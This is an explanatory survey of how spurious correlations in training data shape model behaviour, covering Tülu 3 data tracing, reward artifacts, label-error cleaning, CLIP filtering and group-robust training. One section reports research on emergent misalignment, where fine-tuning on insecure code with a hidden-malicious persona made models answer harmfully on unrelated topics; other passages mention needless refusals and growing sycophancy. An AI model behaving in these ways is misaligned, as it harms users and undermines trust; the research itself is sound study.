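Murray and colleagues tested a grid of small sums, and Haiku rejected most of them. The exceptions included sums of two equal numbers and sums where one number was twice the other. Sonnet 4.5 made the same mistake less consistently. The researchers also gave Haiku many versions of one question, 20 times each:

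| Share of "no" answers | Prompts |
|---|---|
| 100% | "Is 2+5=7?", "Does 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" |
| 20% | "Will 2+5=7?" |
| 0% | "Is it true that 2+5=7?" and "Is two+five=seven?" |

They found no clear rule behind these differences. A plausible explanation is that examples meant to teach the model to correct false claims also taught it to answer "no" to questions of this form. But Anthropic doesn't publish its training data, so they couldn't trace the cause.

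### Tracing faults to Tülu 3's data

Ai2 has released all of Tülu 3's post-training data, including about 940,000 examples for SFT. Murray and colleagues searched the data with a second program, TURF. A language model first lists ten features of every prompt and ten of every response in the data. When Tülu 3 gives a bad response, the program identifies the features most responsible for the fault and finds the 1,000 most similar response features in the training data. It then counts the prompt features in those examples. The feature of the failing prompt with the highest count is the likely trigger.

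Highly formal vocabulary triggered one unwanted computer program, with a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset.

The program doesn't correct the counts for how common a feature is in the data as a whole, so a feature that occurs almost everywhere could also have a high count. A high count therefore suggests a cause but doesn't prove one. For two other faults, Murray and colleagues added the suspected trigger to ordinary questions and measured the effect.

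- **Mathematical notation.** In one mathematics dataset, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other mathematics sets. In the same dataset, 65% of the responses use sympy, a Python library that Tülu 3 can't run. When the researchers added LaTeX to questions from another source, the model's use of sympy rose by 50%. Its accuracy fell, because it often made up the program's output incorrectly.
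- **Form-like prompts.** Some of the data train the model to extract information from a text and reply with a word such as "yes". When the researchers gave 1,500 logic questions the same layout, Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, a model with different post-training, barely changed.

The questions in these tests stayed the same, so their difficulty can't explain the losses. A benchmark score can therefore depend partly on whether the layout of its questions matches a particular training dataset.

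### Removing the suspected examples

One of the datasets used to train the language model Tülu 3 has about 11,000 prompts that teach it to push back against users. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something they didn't invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the responses reject the claim. The trained model also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

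Murray and colleagues varied how many of these false questions the training data contained, and how many properly answered questions about real inventions. Removing the false questions or adding true ones made the models reject fewer true facts. Every version still rejected more than 90% of false claims. Leaving out the whole push-back dataset reduced the rejection of true facts further, so examples that don't mention inventions also contributed to it.

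Tülu 3 ends many solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". The phrase appears in 93% of the training responses to problems in that format, which number over 100,000. Models trained after the researchers deleted the phrase from the data never used it, which rules out pre-training as the source.

A model can learn a correlation from relatively few examples. Only 220 of Tülu 3's training prompts, about one in 4,300, teach it that Ai2 made it, yet it sometimes claims that Ai2 made other companies' models too. Few other examples deal with who made a model, so little in the data contradicts the broader rule that Ai2 made any model it is asked about.

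Reinforcement learning didn't reliably correct these faults. Ai2 also released versions of Tülu 3 saved after each stage of post-training. Across these versions, some links learned in SFT grew stronger and others grew weaker. They generally didn't disappear, and the researchers couldn't predict how a given link would change.

### Correlations created by rewards

Reinforcement learning can also create new spurious correlations. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. This happened because a reward for good answers, used to train ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, accidentally favoured answers that mentioned such creatures.

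According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the word "goblin" became 175% more common after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so its responses mentioned goblins almost 80 times as often, on average, as responses in other modes. But a third of the mentions came from other modes, because a feedback loop in training had spread the pattern.

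A creature metaphor is harmless and easy to notice, but a reward can favour a less visible feature in the same way. Nobody wrote an example to teach the resulting habit, so searching the curated examples alone might not reveal it.

### Traits that curation adds to a task

Dataset builders can add a trait to every example without intending models to learn it. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) use this to explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow harmful task starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning a model on code with hidden security flaws.

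In the causal account, the curator's instructions are a common cause of two things in the data. They determine the task, which is writing insecure code, and also a persona, which is a consistent manner of responding. Here the persona is that of someone hiding malicious intent. Both are present in every example, so nothing in the data separates them. For a prompt *x* and response *y*, the model's behaviour is a mixture over personas *p*:

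P(*y* | *x*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*, *p*) × P(*p* | *x*).

Suppose a model gives harmful answers 50% of the time under the malicious persona and never under any other. If that persona has a 1% probability on an ordinary question, 0.5% of responses are harmful. If fine-tuning raises the persona's probability to 20% on every kind of prompt, 10% of responses are harmful, even though the fine-tuning data contained only code.

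An experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this account. When they presented the same insecure code as teaching material, the broad misalignment did not appear. The task was the same in both versions, so the difference must come from the framing.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also explain why the persona has such a strong effect. They assume that training on the persona pushes the model's weights in the same direction in every example, while training on a varied task pushes them in many directions. The persona's contributions then add up, just as the contributions of correct labels do in a noisy dataset. If the persona's push is also much stronger than the task's, the largest component of the weight change approximates the persona. Preventing training from changing the weights along that component reduced harmful answers on unrelated subjects, as the theory predicts.

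The size of the original effect depends on whether incoherent responses are included. In the insecure-code experiment, 59.1% of the model's responses to general questions counted as misaligned with incoherent responses included, but only 4.0% did with them left out.

Those data were artificial, so the researchers also tried real Reddit posts about personal finance. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 2,385 posts that GPT-4o had classified as right-leaning and 1,022 neutral ones. On subjects such as healthcare and gun control, the probability of a right-leaning response rose from 0.336 to 0.473. The quality of the model's financial advice also fell, from 1.69 to 0.77 on a five-point scale. The researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the original, not with one trained on a politically balanced sample, so some of the shift could come from Reddit's style in general.

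### Three training methods compared

Some training methods might be less sensitive than others to spurious correlations in curated data. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a Scale AI study, compares three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to prefer the better of two responses. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) uses single responses marked as good or bad.

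The researchers made nine datasets with deliberate faults. In one, correct answers to questions about a document contained an irrelevant date. In another, every correct answer to an arithmetic problem lay between 1 and 5. The fault affected either 10% or 90% of the examples. The researchers used three sizes of Llama 3 model, trained 162 models in total, and tested them on a wider range of questions.

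More faulty data often reduced accuracy, but in some arithmetic tests accuracy rose slightly. DPO and KTO did better than SFT in arithmetic. SFT did better on most of the document questions, with typical scores of 0.40 to 0.48 compared with 0.30 to 0.34. In two of the three instruction-following tasks, accuracy was so low at both levels of faulty data that the comparison is not very informative.

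No method was safest overall. The experiment had no fault-free version, so it can't show how much harm the first 10% did. Some of the faults also aren't shortcuts in the usual sense. In one dataset, every affected example gave "no answer" as the right response, so a model that learns to say this is following its training data.

### Low-quality text in continued pre-training

A lot of web text is neither random nor useful. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) found that a low-quality part of the web corpus FineWeb contained templated listings, repeated boilerplate and fragments that read like advertisements. Such text has a consistent style that a model can learn, unlike the random tokens in the GPT-2 experiments.

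Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested the effect of short, popular posts from Twitter (now X). They continued pre-training four models, all already post-trained, on such posts. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. Control posts had more than 100 tokens and no such reactions. Each set had about 1.2 million tokens. All the models then received the same short round of instruction training.

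The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on hard school science questions, which it answered with written reasoning, and on a test of finding information in long texts.

| Share of junk in the posts | Science questions | Long texts |
|---|---|---|
| No posts at all | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 |

Training on the control posts also lowered performance somewhat, so part of the loss comes from training on Twitter posts of any kind. The rest of the loss grew with the share of junk posts. After training on junk posts alone, the model gave no reasoning before 84% of its wrong science answers. It seems to have learned brevity from short posts, which rarely contain step-by-step reasoning, and then answered just as briefly on questions that need such reasoning.

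Brevity explains only part of the damage. When Xing and colleagues selected posts by popularity alone, the junk model scored 16.6 points below its control on the science questions, compared with 10.0 points when they selected by length alone. The damage was also hard to undo. After further instruction training with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk posts, the model was still 17.3 points below the original on the science questions. Criticism from a stronger model restored much of the missing reasoning, but that criticism also supplied some of the logic and facts.

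The harm depended on the kind of junk. In a second experiment, GPT-4o-mini classified posts as junk if their content was clickbait or made exaggerated claims. A model trained only on this junk scored 67.7 on the science questions, but replacing a fifth of it with better posts raised the score to 77.6, slightly above the original model's. This makes it doubtful that a modest share of such posts does much harm in a full pre-training corpus, where most of the text is something else.

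Results from other studies also depend on the kind of fault in the text. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) reports that models trained with a high rate of incorrect data predicted clean text only slightly worse. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that when text was artificially degraded in steps, training on better text generally also improved predictions of worse text. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) defines a dataset's quality as the share of samples without added noise, so a dataset with noise in a quarter of its samples scores 0.75. This score doesn't measure whether the faults follow a pattern, and a word like "elucidate" also appears in good prompts.

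### Pre-training text or post-training data

Researchers have traced specific misplaced behaviours almost entirely to post-training data. For Tülu 3, removing or adding particular examples changed the behaviour. The goblins came from a reward, and the personas came from how people assembled fine-tuning data. The FlanV2 prompts used to test for grammatical shortcuts are also part of Tülu 3's post-training data.

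The evidence about pre-training is less direct. The Twitter experiment used the pre-training objective, but on models that were already trained and with a tiny, extreme set of text. None of these studies removed a natural pattern from a full pre-training corpus, retrained a large model and showed that a misplaced behaviour had disappeared. Such a test would be very expensive, and companies rarely publish their corpora. Tülu 3's post-training set, by contrast, is public and small enough to search and retrain on. The lack of cases traced to pre-training therefore doesn't show that it is a minor cause.

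Pre-training and fine-tuning probably also interact. In the persona account, the model learns a way of responding in pre-training, and fine-tuning makes it more likely. Pre-training may also be why language was one of the strongest features in *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*.

### Larger and newer models

Increasing a model's size doesn't reliably reduce its use of shortcuts. Murray and colleagues measured three learned links in the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Tülu 3. The smallest model followed the links most consistently, but all three followed them to a significant degree. This is the best comparison available because all three versions were trained on the same SFT data.

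Shuieh and colleagues thought that larger models might be more robust but called their evidence inconclusive. Claude Opus 4.5 gave far fewer false contradictions and needless refusals than the smaller Haiku 4.5, but it more often wrote unneeded code and ignored distress. The two models may also differ in training, not only in size. Greater depth can even be a disadvantage, as Zhang and colleagues found with random tokens.

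Models have changed a great deal since late 2025, and many published faults have faded. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 well-known findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Judging by the trend, 44% of the effects had shrunk to a fifth of their original size or less, and another 34% had weakened. Those that faded were mostly failures of ability, such as miscounting letters. Models judging other models' answers still preferred longer ones, though less strongly than before. Length is a surface feature, much like formal vocabulary. The tendency to praise what the user already prefers had grown stronger.

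Given these trends, a model from autumn 2026 may no longer reject 5+8=13. Other misplaced behaviour may remain, because a company can correct one known example and leave similar correlations in its training data.

Other recent work tries to predict such effects before training. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a language model reads a fine-tuning dataset and reports its harmful patterns, how common they are, and any cue in the prompts that triggers a behaviour. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) sets a more open task, in which a model must predict what surprising change, if any, a dataset would cause. The researchers can then compare the prediction with the trained model's responses. Including datasets with no notable effect matters because almost any large dataset contains accidental patterns, and a model won't necessarily learn all of them.

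## Cleaning data and correcting models, from 2019

Researchers who find faults in a dataset can repair the data or change how a model learns from them. An influential method of each kind dates from 2019. Confident learning looks for examples whose labels conflict with a model's predictions, so that people can correct or remove them. Group distributionally robust optimisation, which Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds, gives more weight to the groups on which a model performs worst. The two methods can work against each other. If a model relies on the background, its predictions will conflict with the label of a mislabelled duck on water, but also with the label of a correctly labelled duck on grass. Confident learning might therefore flag the duck on grass for removal, although it belongs to a group that the other method would give more weight.

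### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, estimate which labels are wrong without needing any that are known to be right. Their method works with any classifier that outputs probabilities:

1. Divide the data into parts, and predict the labels of each part with a model trained on the others. The model can't have memorised the labels it is predicting.
2. For each class, take all the examples that carry its label and average the probability that the model gives to that class. This average is the class's threshold.
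3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold, and choose the most probable of them. If it differs from the recorded label, the example is a suspected error. If no class reaches its threshold, leave the example out of the count.
4. Count the examples for each pair of recorded and suspected true class, and scale the counts up to the full number of examples with each recorded label. This gives an estimate of how often people or software confuse each pair of classes.
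5. Remove the suspected errors and train a new model, with extra weight for classes that lost many examples.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8 for landbirds and 0.6 for waterbirds. A photograph labelled "landbird" that gets a probability of 0.65 for "waterbird" is a suspected error, but one labelled "waterbird" that gets 0.7 for "landbird" is not, because the model is usually more confident than that about landbirds. If 1,000 photographs are labelled "landbird", and 720 of them count as landbirds, 80 as waterbirds and 200 as neither, the estimated error rate is 80/800, or 10%, which implies that about 100 of the 1,000 labels are wrong.

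Northcutt and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the method finds all the wrong labels and no others. The model's probabilities must not be too far off, and each label must be more likely for the class it names than for any other class. The errors must also depend only on the true class, but Wei and colleagues found with CIFAR that human labellers' errors often depend on more than that. In experiments with artificial errors on CIFAR-10, cleaning the data this way gave better results than seven other methods for learning from noisy labels. It also continued to work well when the errors were concentrated in a few pairs of classes.

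### Errors in well-known test sets

Wrong labels in a test set distort the scores of every model tested on it. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to find suspected label errors in ten popular test sets, then showed each one to five workers on Mechanical Turk. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it. The table shows six of the test sets.

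| Test set | Suspected errors checked | Confirmed | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (validation set) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |

The average error rate across all ten datasets was 3.3%. On average, only 51% of the suspected errors were real. Some false alarms were unusual but correctly labelled pictures, such as an airplane photographed from inside its cockpit. On CIFAR-10, four out of five suspected errors were false alarms. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found that the CIFAR-10 labels confident learning flagged as wrong did not match those people considered wrong.

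Confident learning also misses errors. Experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet pictures and found problems with 41.4% of the labels it had flagged and 16.0% of those it hadn't. Since it had left about 89% of the pictures unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues estimated that the true error rate was closer to 20% than to 6%. But in more than half of the unflagged pictures with problems, the recorded label and another label both applied. Only 3.2% of the unflagged pictures clearly belonged to a different class.

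Correcting the test labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but the ranking changed greatly on the pictures whose original label was clearly wrong. On those pictures, NASNet, a large network, ranked first at predicting the original labels but 29th at predicting the corrected ones. The smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger networks learn the patterns in label errors more closely, so smaller ones may be the better choice when many labels are wrong.

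The choice of pictures probably exaggerated this reversal. The alternative labels came from a ResNet-50, and a picture counted as clearly mislabelled only if most workers agreed with the model's label. ResNet-50 therefore had an advantage on the corrected labels, where it came second, and the closely related ResNet-18 probably did too.

### Filtering image-text pairs

Nobody can check billions of web images by hand, so dataset builders usually use a trained CLIP model to filter them. They keep an image and its caption if the cosine similarity between the two exceeds a threshold, which was 0.28 for LAION-2B. A snapshot of a dog with the caption "best day ever" would probably fall below it.

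*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for comparing data filters. It provides 12.8 billion image-text pairs from Common Crawl and fixes the network, training code and amount of computation, so only the choice of data varies. The table shows zero-shot results at the largest scale, with the average over six ImageNet variants in the last column.

| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Variants |
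|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 61.2% |
| LAION-2B's rules | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 63.7% |
| Top 30% by CLIP similarity | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 65.5% |
| Top 30%, and image resembles ImageNet | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 67.9% |

Every model processed 12.8 billion examples in total, so the last one saw each pair about nine times. Discarding pairs at random did not help, so the benefit came from which pairs the filters removed. The best filter has an advantage on these tests because it selects images similar to those in ImageNet. It raised accuracy by 6.9 points on ImageNet and 6.7 points on the variants, so the gap between them was almost unchanged.

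A CLIP model with higher ImageNet performance does not necessarily select better training data. *Data Filtering Networks* (Fang, Jose and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model with about 30% lower ImageNet performance than OpenAI's CLIP selected equally good data. The quality of the filter's own training data mattered much more. The researchers trained filters on 10 million well-matched image-text pairs and gradually replaced these with unfiltered ones. The filters' ImageNet accuracy fell steadily, but their ability to select good data dropped as soon as even a small share of the pairs was unfiltered.

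Their best filter was trained first on 357 million pairs with human-verified captions, then on three standard datasets, including ImageNet. It kept the top 15% of DataComp's pairs. A CLIP model trained on those pairs reached 81.4% on ImageNet, 2.2 points more than the best DataComp model.

Dataset builders have also begun to filter data with models that can answer questions about images. *Trust the Model* (2025) trained a small one to score image-text pairs and kept about 3,500 of 20,000. Among other checks, the paper tested whether the remaining pairs had higher CLIP similarity, but that test can't reveal mistakes that CLIP and the scoring model share.

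### What the filters remove

A filter that uses a model to score data can pass on that model's biases. If a CLIP model associates polar bears with snow, it may give a lower score to a correctly captioned polar bear on grass, and the filter may discard one of the few examples that contradict the shortcut. On CounterAnimal, though, models trained on filtered data generally lost less accuracy on unusual backgrounds than models trained on unfiltered data. The risk may be greater when a model filters its own training data. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) warns that such a model tends to select examples that confirm what it has already learned, and uses a data-mixing strategy to counter this.

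*Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) measures what filters remove by comparing three sets of 5 billion English image-text pairs. One set was selected at random, one with a CLIP filter, and one with a classifier trained to recognise matching pairs. The table shows the accuracy of models trained on each set.

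| Task | Random | CLIP filter | Other filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes, from ten examples each | 69.3% | 71.3% | 71.5% |
| Where a Dollar Street photograph was taken | 27.5% | 17.2% | 12.2% |
| Country of a GeoDE photograph | 31.2% | 21.8% | 13.2% |
| Objects in Dollar Street photographs, zero-shot | 50.6% | 48.6% | 52.9% |

Dollar Street and GeoDE contain photographs of everyday objects from around the world. Both filters improved results on ImageNet but made models much worse at recognising where a photograph was taken. The filters seem to have removed much of what distinguishes one region from another. The models' ability to recognise household objects, shown in the last row, changed by only about two points, and one of the filters improved it.

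Adding data has roughly the opposite effect to filtering it. When Wang and colleagues increased an unfiltered multilingual dataset from 10 billion to 100 billion pairs, their largest model's accuracy on the Dollar Street location task rose from 40.9% to 46.3%, but its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose only from 74.4% to 75.1%. A developer who judged data by ImageNet alone would therefore favour filtering and see little reason to collect more.

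Filters can also affect how people appear in the data. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) found that CLIP filtering of DataComp's pairs removed some already under-represented groups at higher rates than other groups. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and Wilson, 2025) compared 131 CLIP models and found that those trained on data from more sophisticated filters tended to show more social bias. But the result depends on the measure. In the Google experiment, the CLIP filter roughly halved the models' tendency to match random images with "male" rather than "female".

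### Training for the worst group

Instead of removing data, researchers can change how much each example counts in training. (Others change the features or the images, as NMTune and stain correction do.) Ordinary training minimises the average error over all examples. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises

max over groups *g* of the average error in group *g*.

During training, each group, such as waterbirds on land, has a weight *q*, which changes after every step according to

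*q*(g) ← *q*(g) × exp(η × error in *g*), rescaled so that the weights add up to 1.

With a step size η of 0.01, if one group's error stays 0.8 higher than another's for 100 steps, its weight relative to the other group's grows by a factor of about 2.2. Improving the model on that group then reduces the weighted training loss by more.

Unlike Group DRO, Just Train Twice, which Evan Zheran Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, doesn't require a group label for every training image. It first trains an ordinary model for a short time and lists the training examples that the model gets wrong. It then trains a new model, giving the listed examples extra weight. The method assumes that the first model has learned the shortcut, so that most of its mistakes are on examples where the shortcut fails. The first model's training stops early because a network that has fitted every example makes no mistakes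 to list.

Last-layer retraining freezes all but the final layer of a trained network, then retrains that layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. This works only if the network has already learned to recognise the bird as well as the background, so that only the weights on those features need correcting. *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) found that the method also greatly improves CLIP's worst-group accuracy.

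*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) reports worst-group accuracies for these methods on Waterbirds and two other image datasets.

| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
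| Last-layer retraining | Validation only | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 20.8 points on Waterbirds, 5.8 on MetaShift and 1.2 on NICO++, where the gain is within the variation between runs. Success on Waterbirds, where one artificial shortcut accounts for most of the failures, is therefore a poor guide to other datasets. Even the Waterbirds gain depends on the baseline, because the worst-group accuracy of ordinary networks varies greatly with when training stops.

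### The need for group labels

Most of these methods work only if the spurious feature is known in advance. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares several ways of correcting a model, and all but one need group labels. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) points out that, in practice, datasets often have no such labels and nobody knows how the groups arose. Methods that train without group labels often still need some on held-out data, for example to choose settings.

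Group labels also cover only the features that someone thought to record, and balancing one feature can unbalance another. Suppose a dataset has 4,750 waterbirds on water and 250 on land, and fences appear in 2% of the pictures of each type of bird, so they don't help a model tell waterbirds from landbirds. But 50 of the 100 waterbirds with fences are on land, perhaps because many of the pictures came from one coastal farm. Giving each waterbird on land a weight of 19 balances the backgrounds, but it also raises the weighted share of waterbirds with a fence to (50 × 19 + 50)/9,500, or about 10.5%. If fences are equally common among landbirds on both backgrounds, the share of landbirds with a fence stays at 2%, and a model can learn to associate fences with waterbirds.

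Similarly, McCoy and colleagues corrected BERT's word-overlap shortcut by training it on new sentence pairs, but it apparently learned another shortcut, about passive premises, from some of those pairs.

### When rare examples look like errors

Label noise makes the choice between deleting and upweighting harder. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 photographs of two kinds of bird, and 500 of the birds are on the other kind's usual background. Random mistakes have flipped 5% of the labels throughout. A model that uses only the background agrees or disagrees with the recorded labels as follows:

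| Photographs | Label correct | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Usual background | 9,025 (agrees) | 475 (disagrees) |
| Unusual background | 475 (disagrees) | 25 (agrees) |

The model's predictions differ from 950 of the labels. Half of these are correct labels on rare birds, and half are wrong labels on ordinary birds. The predictions match the labels of the 25 mislabelled rare birds because those wrong labels match the background.

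Confident learning with this model would flag all 950 cases. The model gives a probability of 0.905 to the class that matches the background, because the recorded label matches the background 90.5% of the time. Each class's threshold is then 0.905² + 0.095², or about 0.83. In all 950 cases, the model gives the other class a probability of 0.905, which is above that threshold.

Just Train Twice would pick out the same 950 photographs but give them more weight. The next table shows how each treatment changes the training data, counting each photograph by its weight. It also includes an alternative that puts every bird on a random new background and keeps its recorded label.

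| Treatment | Wrong labels | Bird agrees with label | Background agrees with label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 95% | 90.5% |
| Delete the 950 | 0.3% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Give the 950 a weight of 9.5 | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| Give the 950 a weight of 20 | 34% | 66% | 32% |
| Random new backgrounds | 5% | 95% | 50% |

Deleting the 950 removes almost all the label errors, but it also makes the background a perfect predictor of the remaining labels, because the only rare birds left are the 25 mislabelled ones. Giving the 950 a weight of 9.5 instead makes the background useless for prediction, but raises the share of wrong labels from 5% to 25%. A weight of 20 creates a reversed shortcut, in which a rule that always picks the class that doesn't match the background agrees with 68% of the labels, slightly more than a rule based on the bird.

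Discarding common photographs has the same drawback as upweighting the 950. If we keep the 950 and a random 950 of the others, the background no longer predicts the label, but about a quarter of the labels are again wrong, and we have lost most of the data.

Even if every background were known, group DRO would also give extra weight to the 475 mislabelled ordinary birds, because a group combines the background with the recorded label. A landbird on land labelled "waterbird" goes into the same group as the real waterbirds on land.

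These numbers are for a model that relies entirely on the background. A model that also uses the bird agrees with more of the correctly labelled rare cases, so a larger share of its disagreements are real label errors. Cleaning is therefore safest when the model depends least on the shortcut, and extra weight works best when few labels are wrong.

The result also depends on which groups contain the errors. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tests methods on data in which up to 60% of the labels in rare groups are wrong and the rest of the data have no added errors. At 60%, 300 of the 500 rare birds in the bird example would have wrong labels, all matching the background. The background-only model would then disagree with only the 200 correct labels. Deleting those examples would only do harm, and the 300 errors would go undetected.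 The paper also notes that Waterbirds contains some mislabelled images, so benchmarks for shortcuts can't entirely avoid label errors.

### Recent attempts to separate the two

Several recent methods look for rare examples without relying only on a model's mistakes. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) looks for training images that a fully trained model classifies correctly but may misclassify after a small perturbation. On Waterbirds, it flagged 169 of the 240 images with unusual backgrounds, along with 293 ordinary images. It flagged rare images at about ten times the rate of common ones, which makes it useful for upweighting, but most entries would be wrong if the flagged images were used as a list of exceptions. Label errors that a network has memorised may be similarly sensitive to small perturbations.

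*Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP to guess each image's background by comparing the image with descriptions such as "a photo of a bird in a forest". In the Waterbirds group where these guesses were least accurate, 72.0% were correct. When the background was inferred from a trained model's mistakes, as in the first stage of Just Train Twice, the corresponding figure was only 16.1%.

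One method used CLIP's predictions to weight the groups and adjusted only the text side of the model. Worst-group accuracy was 86.5%, close to the 87.4% for group DRO with true group labels and well above the 65.9% for an ordinary linear probe. But someone still has to name the suspected feature, and the groups depend on the recorded labels. If many of these labels are wrong, this method too will give weight to mislabelled examples.

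You et al. took the examples that a lightly trained CLIP model misclassified and moved their features towards the centre of their labelled class. This helps with a correctly labelled rare bird, but it would move a mislabelled one towards the wrong class.

Generated images come closest to the last row of the table. Yadav and colleagues use two existing models to locate and outline the bird, then an image generator to replace the background in four different ways. They first train the network to give versions of the same bird similar features, then train it with group DRO. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 92.5%, about the same as with last-layer retraining, but on MetaShift it was 81.7%, nearly nine points higher. Without the first stage of training, the Waterbirds result fell to 89.6%.

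Wrong labels don't affect the matching step, which doesn't use class labels, but the later training does use them. Each generated version inherits the label of its original, so one mislabelled photograph can become several. Applying group DRO from the start lowered performance by roughly 4.8%, which the researchers attribute to overfitting on noisy examples in the rare groups. Giving all groups equal weight for the first two passes avoided this.

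A fourth approach involves no training. *SAGE* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries many wordings of the class descriptions for each image and keeps those that produce the largest difference in similarity between the classes. The method doesn't use a downstream dataset's labels, so errors in those labels can't affect it. But it raised the average worst-group accuracy of five models on Waterbirds only from 36.7% to 44.9%, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

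### Checks without group labels

The simplest check is to look at a random sample of the examples where the model and the labels disagree. Experts in the ImageNet review averaged 67 seconds per label. At that rate, checking all 950 photographs in the bird example would take almost 18 hours, but a sample of 100 would take under two. If about half the labels in the sample are correct and those birds share an unusual background, deleting all 950 photographs would make the model rely more on the background as a shortcut.

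The reviewer has to look at the bird as well as the background, because a landbird on land that was mislabelled as a waterbird has the same recorded label and the same kind of background as a correctly labelled waterbird on land.

Software can do part of this work if someone suspects that the background is the problem. One classifier can learn from cut-out birds and another from backgrounds with the birds removed. If the bird classifier recognises every bird, its predictions differ from all 500 wrong labels in the example. The 475 photographs where only the background classifier's prediction differs from the label are the rare, correctly labelled ones, which should stay in the data. Real classifiers will separate the two groups less cleanly, but photographs whose labels conflict only with the background classifier's predictions are still poor candidates for deletion.

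Another useful test is to show the model the same bird on several backgrounds. If the model's answer changes, it is using the background. This test doesn't require group labels or the bird's correct name. To check a web filter, a developer can measure how much of each language, region or type of image it removed.

The test set needs the most care. If a developer cleans it by deleting every example that the background-only model contradicts, that model will score 100% on what remains. Leaving the errors in also distorts worst-group accuracy. In the bird example, half of the images recorded as "waterbird on land" are really landbirds, so a model that identified every bird correctly would score only 50% in that group. Correcting a few hundred test labels by hand, especially for unusual examples, may therefore be more useful than automatically cleaning a much larger training set.
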